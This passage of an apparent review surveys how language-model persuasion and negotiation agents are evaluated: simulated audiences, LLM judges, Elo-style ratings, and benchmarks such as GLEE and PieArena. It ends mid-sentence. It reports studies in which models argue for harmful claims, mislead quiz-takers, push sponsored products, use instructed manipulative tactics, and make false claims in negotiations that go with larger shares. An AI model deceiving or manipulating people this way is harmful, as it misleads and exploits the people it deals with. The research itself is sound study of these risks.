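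Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some, such as trying to persuade participants to join a terrorist group, would be unethical. Researchers therefore often use a second model to play the audience or to judge the text.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested simulated audiences against records from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that changed the poster's view and one that did not. Eight models then played the poster and judged every reply separately. The researchers measured agreement with the following statistic, called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement:

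κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

GPT-5.5 did best, matching the real outcome 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (kappa = 0.18). GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.08. People might also struggle to predict a stranger's reaction, so some of the disagreement may be due to the difficulty of the task.

Some of the errors were systematic, however. Half of the replies had changed the poster's view, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged that about 80% would, and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. The same persuader would therefore look much stronger with one simulated audience than with the other. Using several models would not necessarily solve the problem, because they agreed with each other much more than with people. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the models favored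 replies that stayed close to the original post.

Some researchers give the simulated audience an explicit rule for updating its beliefs. The program in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) updates a set of linked beliefs after each message, then turns the result into a reply. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) prompted models to follow equations from psychology and economics, including some that underweight new evidence. They measured error against the equations, so a model that follows them has a low error even if people don't behave that way.

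A judge has the simpler task of saying which of two texts is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote averages out individual differences. A fairer test left out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the model with the remaining raters. In 84% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the omitted rater did. This supports using such a judge to predict which text people will call persuasive, but people can call a text persuasive without changing their own minds.

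Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which has a model argue for 600 claims, some of them plainly harmful, to a simulated user. A second model labels each message as a persuasion attempt or not. With obvious refusals excluded, its labels matched the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time (kappa of 0.66). But it did no better than chance at rating how hard a model was trying on a 100-level scale.

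GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 harmful topics, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Developers can fix this kind of inconsistency without knowing whether anyone would have believed the arguments.

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behavior. They tested the model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

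### Informing people and misleading them

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence a person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. Their measure of success counts any change in belief or behavior, so it can't by itself show whether the change came from rational persuasion or manipulation.

Researchers can measure part of this distinction by using questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some answered alone, while the others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

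| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Person argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Person argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Recording only how often people followed the persuader's advice would have made Claude look better than the human persuaders and hidden that it also did more damage. The study also needed the group that answered alone, because people are sometimes wrong without being persuaded. That group was wrong 30% of the time, while people gave the wrong answer Claude was arguing for 46% of the time.

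Participants also seemed to learn from experience. The share who followed Claude's misleading advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its truthful advice did not clearly fall. A test with only one question would therefore overstate how well Claude could keep misleading the same person.

Most political questions have no correct answer, so researchers check the persuader's claims instead. In the 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, it was more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. In a separate test, a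 model told to make up information produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Fact-checking what a model wrote doesn't show what people came to believe. Someone may ignore a false claim, or get the wrong impression from a one-sided selection of true ones. Testing people's knowledge before and after the conversation would help. *DeliberationBench* instead compares their changes of opinion with those seen in deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. If a model moves people in the same direction, that is some evidence that it informs them, although well-informed people can still be wrong.

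Researchers can also tell people how a model tried to influence them and see whether they stand by their decision. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered readers the $1 again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, the share of readers who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. The share fell by about 1 point in the group that used the search engine. Some of these readers may have given up a book they still wanted because they resented the manipulation. Warning readers in advance and labelling the sponsored books made little difference, since 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning.

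## How can agents be ranked when results depend on the opponent?

In a persuasion experiment, every persuader can talk to a random sample of the same population, so researchers can compare average effects directly. When agents bargain with one another, however, each agent's opponents are the other entrants, so an agent may rank highly just because opponents that suit it happened to enter.

### When no order exists

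Suppose three agents, A, B and C, meet in pairs to divide $100. A bluffs about rival offers. B believes these bluffs but concedes slowly, while C ignores them but concedes quickly. This table uses invented figures to show what the agent in each row earns on average.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | $60 | $40 | $50 |
| B | $40 | | $60 | $50 |
| C | $60 | $40 | | $50 |

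If agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, any ranking of the three puts some agent above one that beats it.

Now suppose B's developer enters two more versions of B that play the same way, and all the versions split evenly with each other. A now meets three opponents it can bluff and one it can't, so its average rises to (3 × $60 + $40)/4 = $55. B stays at $50 and C falls to $45. Two extra versions of C would have put B first instead, so the winner depends on which agents are entered, even when none of them changes how it plays.

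In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was catastrophic in hostile environments. An agent that keeps cooperating could rank well or badly depending on how many other entrants also cooperate.

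### Round-robins and ratings

The simplest remedy is a full round-robin, in which every agent plays every other equally often, so that no agent draws easier opponents than another. Agents also swap roles, so that none gains from always being the buyer or always moving first. With both measures, N agents require N(N − 1) ordered pairings, or 156 for 13 agents, with several games per pairing in every configuration. The ranking still depends on which agents are in the pool, as it did in the three-agent example, which was already a round-robin.

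When some pairs have played more than others, researchers often use a rating model. The Elo system, which originated in chess, gives each agent i a rating rᵢ and predicts

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ))

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes how to fit this to a whole set of results at once. One chooses the ratings that minimise

−Σ [u × ln P + (1 − u) × ln(1 − P)]

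where u is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It can also be a share of the money, such as 0.6.

For the three agents in the table, the best-fitting ratings are equal, so the model wrongly predicts an even split in every match. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) adds that when results form a cycle, the ratings depend on how often each pair plays. Here, A would rank first if it rarely played C, and B would rank first if it rarely played A.

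Elo can also go wrong when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but no Elo ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

| Match | True win rate | Elo's prediction if all pairs play equally often | Elo's prediction if A and C never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
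| A against B | 55% | 67% | 55% |
| B against C | 52% | 64% | 52% |
| A against C | 90% | 78% | 57% |

Elo fails here because it assumes that skill is additive, so A's advantage over C must equal A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition for Elo to fit perfectly, which is that L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0 for every three agents. L(i, j) is the log-odds that i beats j, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a win rate of p. In the example, the sum is 0.20 + 0.08 − 2.20 = −1.92.

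The same paper proposes a multidimensional version of Elo. In its simplest form, each agent gets two extra numbers, a and b, and the rating difference rᵢ − rⱼ in the formula becomes rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. With the added term, the formula can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This improves the predictions, but agents in a cycle still have no correct order. Cycles may be uncommon in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) claims in its subtitle that real-world games "are transitive, not additive". If so, a ranking can be correct even when the ratings used to produce it predict individual matches badly.

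### How GLEE adjusts for unequal games

GLEE's data fall well short of a full round-robin in every configuration, averaging about 0.5 games per pair of models and configuration in bargaining, 0.3 in negotiation and 0.2 in persuasion. Shapira and colleagues therefore compare models with a linear regression, fitted separately for each family of games and each outcome. For bargaining it has the form

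Payoff = constant + market + Alice's discount factor + Bob's discount factor + scale + Alice's model + Bob's model + error

Each term is a number that the regression estimates for one setting. "Market" has eight values, one for each combination of deadline, information and free text. If a model played many games in which money lost its value quickly, the discount terms account for that disadvantage, so it doesn't lower the model's own estimate.

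This works if the effects simply add up. In the regression, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earns 8.3 percentage points more than o3-mini as Alice in bargaining, and this gap is the same whoever plays Bob and however quickly money loses value. When Shapira and colleagues study particular pairings, they replace the two model terms with one term for each of the 169 pairs. The gap can then vary with the opponent, but still not with the configuration. If an agent bargains well only when its money loses value quickly, its estimate depends partly on how often that was the case in its games.

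Shapira and colleagues checked the regression against XGBoost and CatBoost, two methods that can detect non-additive effects. They trained all three on 80% of the games and predicted the rest, repeating this with 100 random seeds. For Alice's payoff in bargaining, all three had a typical error of 0.134, or 13.4 percentage points. The largest improvement over the regression was in persuasion, where CatBoost reduced the error in predicting efficiency from 0.388 to 0.378. The researchers conclude that the relationships are largely linear.

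The check supports using the regression to predict outcomes, but it is weak evidence about small differences between models. Most of the error comes from variation between individual games. If the regression missed an effect that typically moved payoffs by one percentage point, its error would rise only from 13.4 to 13.44 points, which rounding would hide. But one point is enough to reorder many of the models. The next table gives the estimated payoffs of five of them, in percentage points relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

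| Model | Bargaining, Alice | Bargaining, Bob | Negotiation, Alice | Negotiation, Bob | Persuasion, Alice | Persuasion, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.9 | −0.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | −0.1 | 21.0 |
| Mistral Large | −1.0 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.0 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 25.3 |
| o3-mini | −6.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 24.2 |
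| 95% margin of error | ±0.7 | ±0.6 | ±0.6 | ±0.6 | ±2.4 | ±4.2 |

No model is best in every game and role. Mistral Large has the highest payoff as a buyer in both negotiation and persuasion but is among the weaker bargainers. In bargaining, o3-mini ranks last of the 13 models as Alice but third as Bob, so testing it in only one role would have been misleading. Results also depend on the opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best model on average as Bob in bargaining, but the best model for Alice against it is Mistral Large, which ranks 11th overall as Alice.

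### Choosing a model as a game

Someone who needs an agent to bargain for them may care less about the average ranking than about which model to choose, given what the other side is likely to choose. Shapira and colleagues treat this as a game in its own right. Alice's user and Bob's user each pick one of the 13 models, knowing the family of games but not the configuration, and each wants the highest average payoff. The researchers found four equilibria, in which neither user would gain by switching models alone:

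| Game | Alice's model | Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Negotiation | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Negotiation | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 2 |
| Persuasion | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large |

These equilibria have no confidence intervals, but we can estimate how precise the underlying payoffs are. Each pair of models played about 199 bargaining games. With a typical error of 13.4 points per game, a pair's average has a standard error of about 13.4/√199 = 0.95 points, and the difference between two averages has a 95% margin of about 2.6 points. The gap between Alice's best models and her second-worst is 2.8 points, only slightly larger than that margin. In persuasion, with about 80 games per pair, the margin is about 11 points for Alice and 26 for Bob.

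An equilibrium also depends on 24 comparisons, because each of the two users could switch to any of 12 other models. Even random payoffs would usually produce at least one equilibrium. In any given pair, Alice's model would have a 1 in 13 chance of being her best reply to Bob's, and Bob's would have the same chance of being his best reply to hers, so the 169 pairs would contain one equilibrium on average. The four equilibria found in three games are close to the three expected by chance.

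The error bars are therefore probably too wide to establish these particular equilibria, although the models in them are mostly reasonable choices. In persuasion, for instance, the equilibrium pairs the models with the highest average payoff in each role. A direct test would be to resample the games many times, recalculate the equilibria and count how often each one reappears.

GLEE's users choose a model once and know every payoff in advance, but Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, studied users who have to learn which model works. They had every pair of ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, play five simple games without conversation, 300 times each. The best model again depended on the game. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the smallest, came first in an auction and in Chicken, a game in which both players lose most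 if neither backs down. Llama 3.3 70B came first in a game between two firms deciding how much to produce.

They then tested programs, called selectors, that choose a model in each of 300 rounds without knowing which model the opponent is using. The score averaged the payoff from the game and the saving on computing cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The best selector used Thompson sampling, which estimates each model's score and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a random plausible score for each model and picks the model with the highest draw. It therefore often tries models with uncertain scores at first and later settles on good ones.

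Thompson sampling beat the other selectors in every game, including a language model that read the history and chose which model to play, but it never matched the best single model. In the production game, it scored 47.7 out of 100, compared with 72.6 for Llama 3.1 8B used in every round. Part of this gap arose because Thompson sampling had to learn which model was best, which nobody would know in advance. A selector that knew the opponent's model scored higher still, at 80.7. Each selector had only one run of 300 rounds against each opponent, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

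### PieArena

PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues released in February 2026, uses a balanced round-robin and far fewer settings than GLEE. In some of its business-school cases, the parties negotiate a single price. In others, they negotiate several terms of a job offer, or a license for an invention whose regulatory approval is uncertain. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, which creates room for a deal. If the inventor thinks approval is 60% likely and the firm thinks 10%, the inventor values a $1 million bonus payable on approval at $600,000, while the firm expects it to cost only $100,000.

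Zhu and colleagues call the surplus the "pie". If the two parties gain s₁ and s₂ compared with walking away, the pie is s₁ + s₂ and the first party's share is s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept the 20 that passed a set of basic tests. One test was a property sale in which the two sides' requirements were incompatible, and to pass, a model had to walk away in all six attempts. The researchers then dropped near-duplicates and unstable models and added newer ones, ending up with 13. Removing near-duplicates reduces the problem that extra versions of B caused in the three-agent example, although four of the 13 are still versions of Grok.

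The benchmark pairs negotiators in three ways. Mirror-play, its name for self-play, measures how much total value two copies of a model can create. In cross-play, different models compete for shares of that value. In human–model play, business students negotiate with GPT-5.

For mirror-play, the researchers compared 20 negotiations per model with 23 between pairs of students. On average, the students created 87% of the maximum joint value, GPT-5 created 96% and Gemini 2.5 Flash created 75%. The researchers also tested a scaffold that tracks the other side's offers and priorities and plans each round. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose to 86%, which was no longer significantly below the students' average. But these averages include only negotiations that ended in a verified deal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached one in all 20 negotiations without the scaffold but in only 12 of 20 with it.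 If failures count as zero, the scaffold lowered its average from 75% to 52%.

In cross-play, each ordered pairing of models negotiated each case six times, and each side spoke first in half of them. Zhu and colleagues rank the models by how they divided the pie, using an extension of the Elo formula. For models i and j in case s, the expected share of the party in role 1 is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^−η), where η = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φₛ

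Here θ is a model's skill, x is +1 if role 1 speaks first and −1 otherwise, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φₛ is role 1's advantage in case s. Actual shares follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ) / (1 + κₛ). Shares in case s are more predictable when κₛ is larger.

The role corrections matter a great deal. In the price-haggling case, one role would get about 62% of the pie when two equally skilled models met, while in a case that favored neither role, the top-ranked model, GPT-5, would get 64% against the bottom-ranked one, ERNIE 4.5. On held-out negotiations, the full formula predicted shares with a mean squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.045 for Elo. Without the corrections for role and speaking order, its error rose to 0.040, slightly higher than that of a simpler win-or-lose model recalibrated to predict shares.

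This formula gives each model the same skill value against every opponent, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A single number also cannot show how much the ranking depends on the case, which these ranks without the scaffold do show.

| Model | All cases | Job offer | License | Price haggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
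| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The differences between many neighboring ranks are within the margin of error, but Claude Opus 4.5's fall from first to 11th is too large to be explained that way. The combined ranking would be a poor guide for a company that wanted an agent to hire staff. Deal rates, which ranged from 79% to 97%, also matter when interpreting the ranking, because a failed negotiation leaves nothing to divide.

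The students had taken a semester-long negotiation course. They got 39.7% of the pie in the 68 analysed negotiations with GPT-5 over the price of a property. But the students were always the sellers, and roles mattered a lot between models, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. In 40 job-offer negotiations with randomly assigned roles, the students got 53.8%. The 95% interval, from 44.5% to 62.9%, is consistent with equal performance but also with a fairly large advantage for the students. The students had received extra coaching on multi-issue deals just before these negotiations, and GPT-5 had the scaffold.

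PieArena also gives each model a behavioral profile. Some measures are calculated, such as how often a model correctly reports what its own deal was worth. GPT-5.2 was always right, while GPT-4.1 was right only 5% of the time. For two other measures, a language model judges the transcripts. It counts false factual claims by checking them against each side's private instructions, and it rates whether a party would be good to do business with again. Gemini 3 Pro made 0.40 false claims per message and Grok 4 made 0.11. The judge's counts correlated at 0.76 with the average of two human annotators, so they are usable but imperfect.

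To see which behavior went with larger shares, the researchers fitted a regression to 3,270 multi-issue deals:

Expected share = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₁ × lie gap + β₂ × format gap + β₃ × reputation gap + β₄ × accuracy gap + constants for the case, the scaffold and each side's model

Each gap is one side's score minus the other's, and the format score records whether a side's final answer followed the required format. An increase of one standard deviation in the lying gap was associated with winning 1.9 percentage points more of the pie, and the same increase in the reputation gap with winning 1.8 points less. Gaps in accuracy and format had no clear association with the share won. The regression cannot establish that lying causes a side to win more. A side that pushes harder might both lie more and win more, and the judge may give a side a lower reputation score because it bargained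 hard.

### Why thousands of games are still 13 models

All the games between GPT-5 and Grok 4 share whatever is peculiar to that pairing. Playing it 1,000 more times measures it more precisely but reveals nothing about how GPT-5 would do against a model outside the pool. Mammadli and colleagues use a formula that separates these two sources of uncertainty. The smallest true difference between models A and B that a test is likely to detect is

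δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M]

M is the number of opponents that both models face, and K is the number of games against each opponent. σ_A and σ_B measure how much each model's results vary between games against the same opponent, and ω measures how much the gap between the models varies across opponents. The 2.8 reflects the usual standards for false alarms and detection.

Suppose A and B belong to a pool of 13, so they share 11 opponents. Let σ_A and σ_B both be 13 percentage points and ω be 6. The smallest detectable difference is 6.1 points with 20 games against each opponent, 5.2 with 200 and 5.1 with unlimited games, so only adding opponents can reduce it much further. In Mammadli and colleagues' data, the share of detectable differences stopped rising at about 150 games per pairing.

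If the claim concerns only the 11 opponents in the pool, ω drops out, and 200 games against each are enough to detect a difference of 1.1 points. The right margin of error therefore depends on the claim. GLEE's margins come from a standard regression, which treats every game as an independent observation. They can support a claim about how these 13 models did against each other, but they are too narrow for a claim about how Claude 3.5 Sonnet bargains with language models in general.

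When observations come in related groups, analysts usually correct for this by clustering. Clustering allows errors within a group to be correlated, so the margin of error depends more on the number of groups than on the number of observations. An analysis of individual purchases in GLEE's persuasion games should cluster at least by game, because one buyer's 20 decisions about one seller are not independent. An analysis meant to apply beyond the particular pairings should also cluster by pairing. Zhu and colleagues do this in their regression on lying and reputation, which has 156 clusters.

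Even those 156 clusters overlap, because each model appears in 24 of them. Clustering by model would account for the overlap, but the usual formulas are unreliable with only 13 clusters, and models from one developer may behave alike. Zhu and colleagues checked the margins of error in PieArena's ranking by resampling negotiations within each pairing, which estimates how much the ranking would change if the same models played again. A simple test of whether the ranking also depends on which models are in the pool would be to remove one model at a time, or all of one developer's models, and see whether the order of the rest changes.

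## What have large matched datasets shown?

An experimenter who wants to know whether conversation helps agents bargain can run the same games twice, with the same models, prompts and payoffs, and allow written messages only the second time. The estimated effect of messages is the average difference between the two runs:

Average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(messages) − Yᵢ(no messages)]

Yᵢ is the result of game i, such as one player's payoff. A company log never contains both terms, but a simulator can produce both.

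A matched dataset shows the average effect of one change across the agents, prompts and configurations it contains. Suppose messages raise efficiency by 10 points when players are patient and lower it by 10 points when they are impatient. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of game would show no average effect, and one in which 80% of games have patient players would show a gain of 6 points. Shapira and colleagues warn that GLEE's averages are very sensitive to its mix of configurations, and recommend that users choose a mix that suits their application.

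This reasoning applies only to what researchers control. They can decide whether agents may write messages, but the agents choose how friendly to be. If friendly agents earn more, the cause could be their friendliness or something else about them.

### Text, information and deadlines in GLEE

The next table shows how GLEE's rules about messages, information and game length affect efficiency, in percentage points calculated from Shapira and colleagues' regression estimates. In bargaining, efficiency means the value left after delays and failed talks. In negotiation, it means making the right decision about whether to trade, and in persuasion, it means the share of good products sold. Each range covers all combinations of the other rules.

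| Change in the rules | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow free text | +0.6 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.1 | −19.0 to −9.0 |
| Reveal the other side's payoffs | −2.9 to −1.2 | +6.8 to +13.2 | −2.3 to +5.2 |
| Hide the last round | +3.0 to +3.7 | −4.2 to +1.0 | |
| Allow ten rounds instead of one | | +9.2 to +10.8 | |
| 95% margin for a comparison with the baseline rules | ±0.5 | ±1.7 | ±2.5 |

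Free text worsened outcomes most in persuasion. When the seller faced a repeat buyer and knew what a good product was worth to the buyer, replacing a yes-or-no signal with written messages lowered the share of good products sold by 13.6 percentage points. It also lowered the share of bad products that buyers declined by 12.7 points. Buyers seem to have become worse at telling good products from bad, since greater suspicion alone would have led them to decline more bad products.

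Shapira and colleagues suggest that a seller can earn trust through consistent behavior when the buyer later learns the truth, and that free text adds noise. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit sellers lying more readily in prose than with a single yes. Converting each written message into a yes or no before the buyer sees it could separate the two explanations. If the buyers then did as well as those in the yes-or-no games, the problem would be the wording rather than the sellers' honesty.

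In GLEE's bargaining games, allowing free text raised efficiency under all four combinations of the other rules, but by at most 1.9 percentage points, or $190 when the players divide $10,000. GLEE has enough games to detect effects that would make little practical difference.

Information had opposite effects in bargaining and negotiation. A likely reason is that ten of GLEE's 16 pairs of product values offer no gain from trade, so negotiators who can see both values know whether to make a deal. In bargaining, a deal is always worth making, and knowing how quickly the other side's money loses value may only give players more to argue about.

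Two of the paper's summary statements do not match its estimates. Shapira and colleagues write that complete information seems to harm bargaining only when agents can write messages, but the estimated loss of efficiency is larger without messages (2.2 to 2.9 points) than with them (1.2 to 1.6). They also write that longer interaction consistently improved results in all three games. But persuasion always lasts 20 rounds, so the effect of length was not tested there, and negotiations with private values were about 4 points less efficient with an undisclosed ending than with ten rounds.

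### When agents know each other's values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied only the information given to agents. They tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In each market, copies of one model played all the roles and were told to maximise their own gains. Agents given "coarse" information learned something general about the others, such as who valued the item most, while those given "full" information learned everyone's exact values and costs.

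One setting was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and a seller can supply it for $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller might ask for $55, and they trade at $60. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $45, just above the seller's cost, while the seller asks for $75, just below the buyer's value. They then don't trade and miss out on a combined gain of $40.

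In the experiment, full information similarly reduced the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models, including these five. The figures are percentages of the largest possible gain.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

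Because the researchers knew the true values, they could trace how gains were lost. The bids and asking prices still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and each model would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gain if every profitable pair had traded. But with full information, sellers using every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers using every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. This is better evidence about the mechanism than GLEE provides for free text, because the researchers measured the change in bids and asking prices that connects the information to the lost trades.

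Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model whose auctions improved with full information, but those auctions were among copies of itself. When Erdogan and colleagues had it trade with three other models in turn, full information lowered the total gains in all three pairings. An effect measured in self-play can therefore reverse when the opponent changes.

In another game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a price. The two-message version, with one offer and one reply, was an ultimatum game. In deals closed with coarse information, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took an average of 68.8% of the surplus. With full information they took 97.3%, close to the equilibrium in which the proposer takes almost everything. Longer talks made the division more even for most models but not for Grok 4.7, whose sellers still took 98.7% when they moved first in six-message games.

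In the third setting, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. With two types of goods, replacing coarse information with full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol already found good trades with coarse information, and full information led it to make more counteroffers that raised its own gain by less than they reduced the other agent's. In the markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, it gained 11 points and the first agent lost 22.5.

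With ten types of goods, good trades were harder to find, and full information helped nine of the ten models. The researchers built these larger markets from only six original ones, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The study supports the narrow conclusion that exact information reduced the gains of most of these models in auctions where nobody could revise a bid, but it doesn't support a general rule for or against disclosure. Traders who could try again after a failed match might recover much of the loss. The margins of error reflect differences between markets, but not how much a model's answers would vary if it faced the same market again.

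### Replacing the negotiator

In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) noted that the announcement did not name the models or the winner, but the description matches a paper from April. In that paper, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 haggle over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, and in 400 of these the buyer valued the product more than the seller did.

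The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to agree. As in GLEE, agents made their offers separately from their messages. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in the 400 listings where both sides could gain.

| Model | Buyer, completed deals | Buyer, failures count as zero | Seller, completed deals | Seller, failures count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
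| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

As the buyer, o3 took about 25 percentage points more of the surplus than Gemini 2.5 Flash, or $25 more when the surplus was $100. Both faced the same sellers over the same listings, so apart from chance, the difference is due to the model. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the largest shares as buyers in every fifth of the price range, so a few expensive items don't explain their lead. Sellers took 63% of the surplus on average, but 68% when o3 played itself and 52% when DeepSeek-V3 played itself.

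In the other 200 listings, no price could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1, as the seller, still agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers, since their averages across all five were exactly a fifth of those rates (2.3% and 1.9%). The sellers, prompts and listings were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that facing o3 caused the losses.

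The evidence about tactics is weaker. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then made the fastest concessions, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Bergemann and colleagues report that aggressive openings and well-judged concessions were "associated" with good results. Their design supports only an association, because they assigned the models and not the openings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second-best seller, yet its opening prices were close to the others' and it made the slowest concessions. With only five models, many traits would line up with the ranking by chance. A direct test would randomly assign one model to open at either two or three times its cost.

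Every agent's prompt also recommended an aggressive opening, so the tournament partly measured how each model acted on that advice. The ranking might differ with a prompt that offered no advice.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training them to imitate another model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training, which rewarded them for their results against GPT-4.1, restored the deal rate but lost some of the gain in surplus share. Because each model is compared with earlier versions of itself, these changes reflect the training rather than the many other differences that separate models such as o3 and GPT-4.1.

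### Prompts written by people

Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated supply chain bargaining and found that changing the provider of the seller's model shifted the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. The level of patience set in the prompt had a larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation their analysis could explain. That share depends on the range of prompts they tried, and would probably be smaller if they had compared only mildly patient and mildly impatient prompts.

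For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Participants could test their prompts in practice scenarios but did not see all of the final scenarios in advance. Over two rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, which included buying a chair, renting a home and agreeing on a job contract. Within each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice.

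A language model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness. Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated

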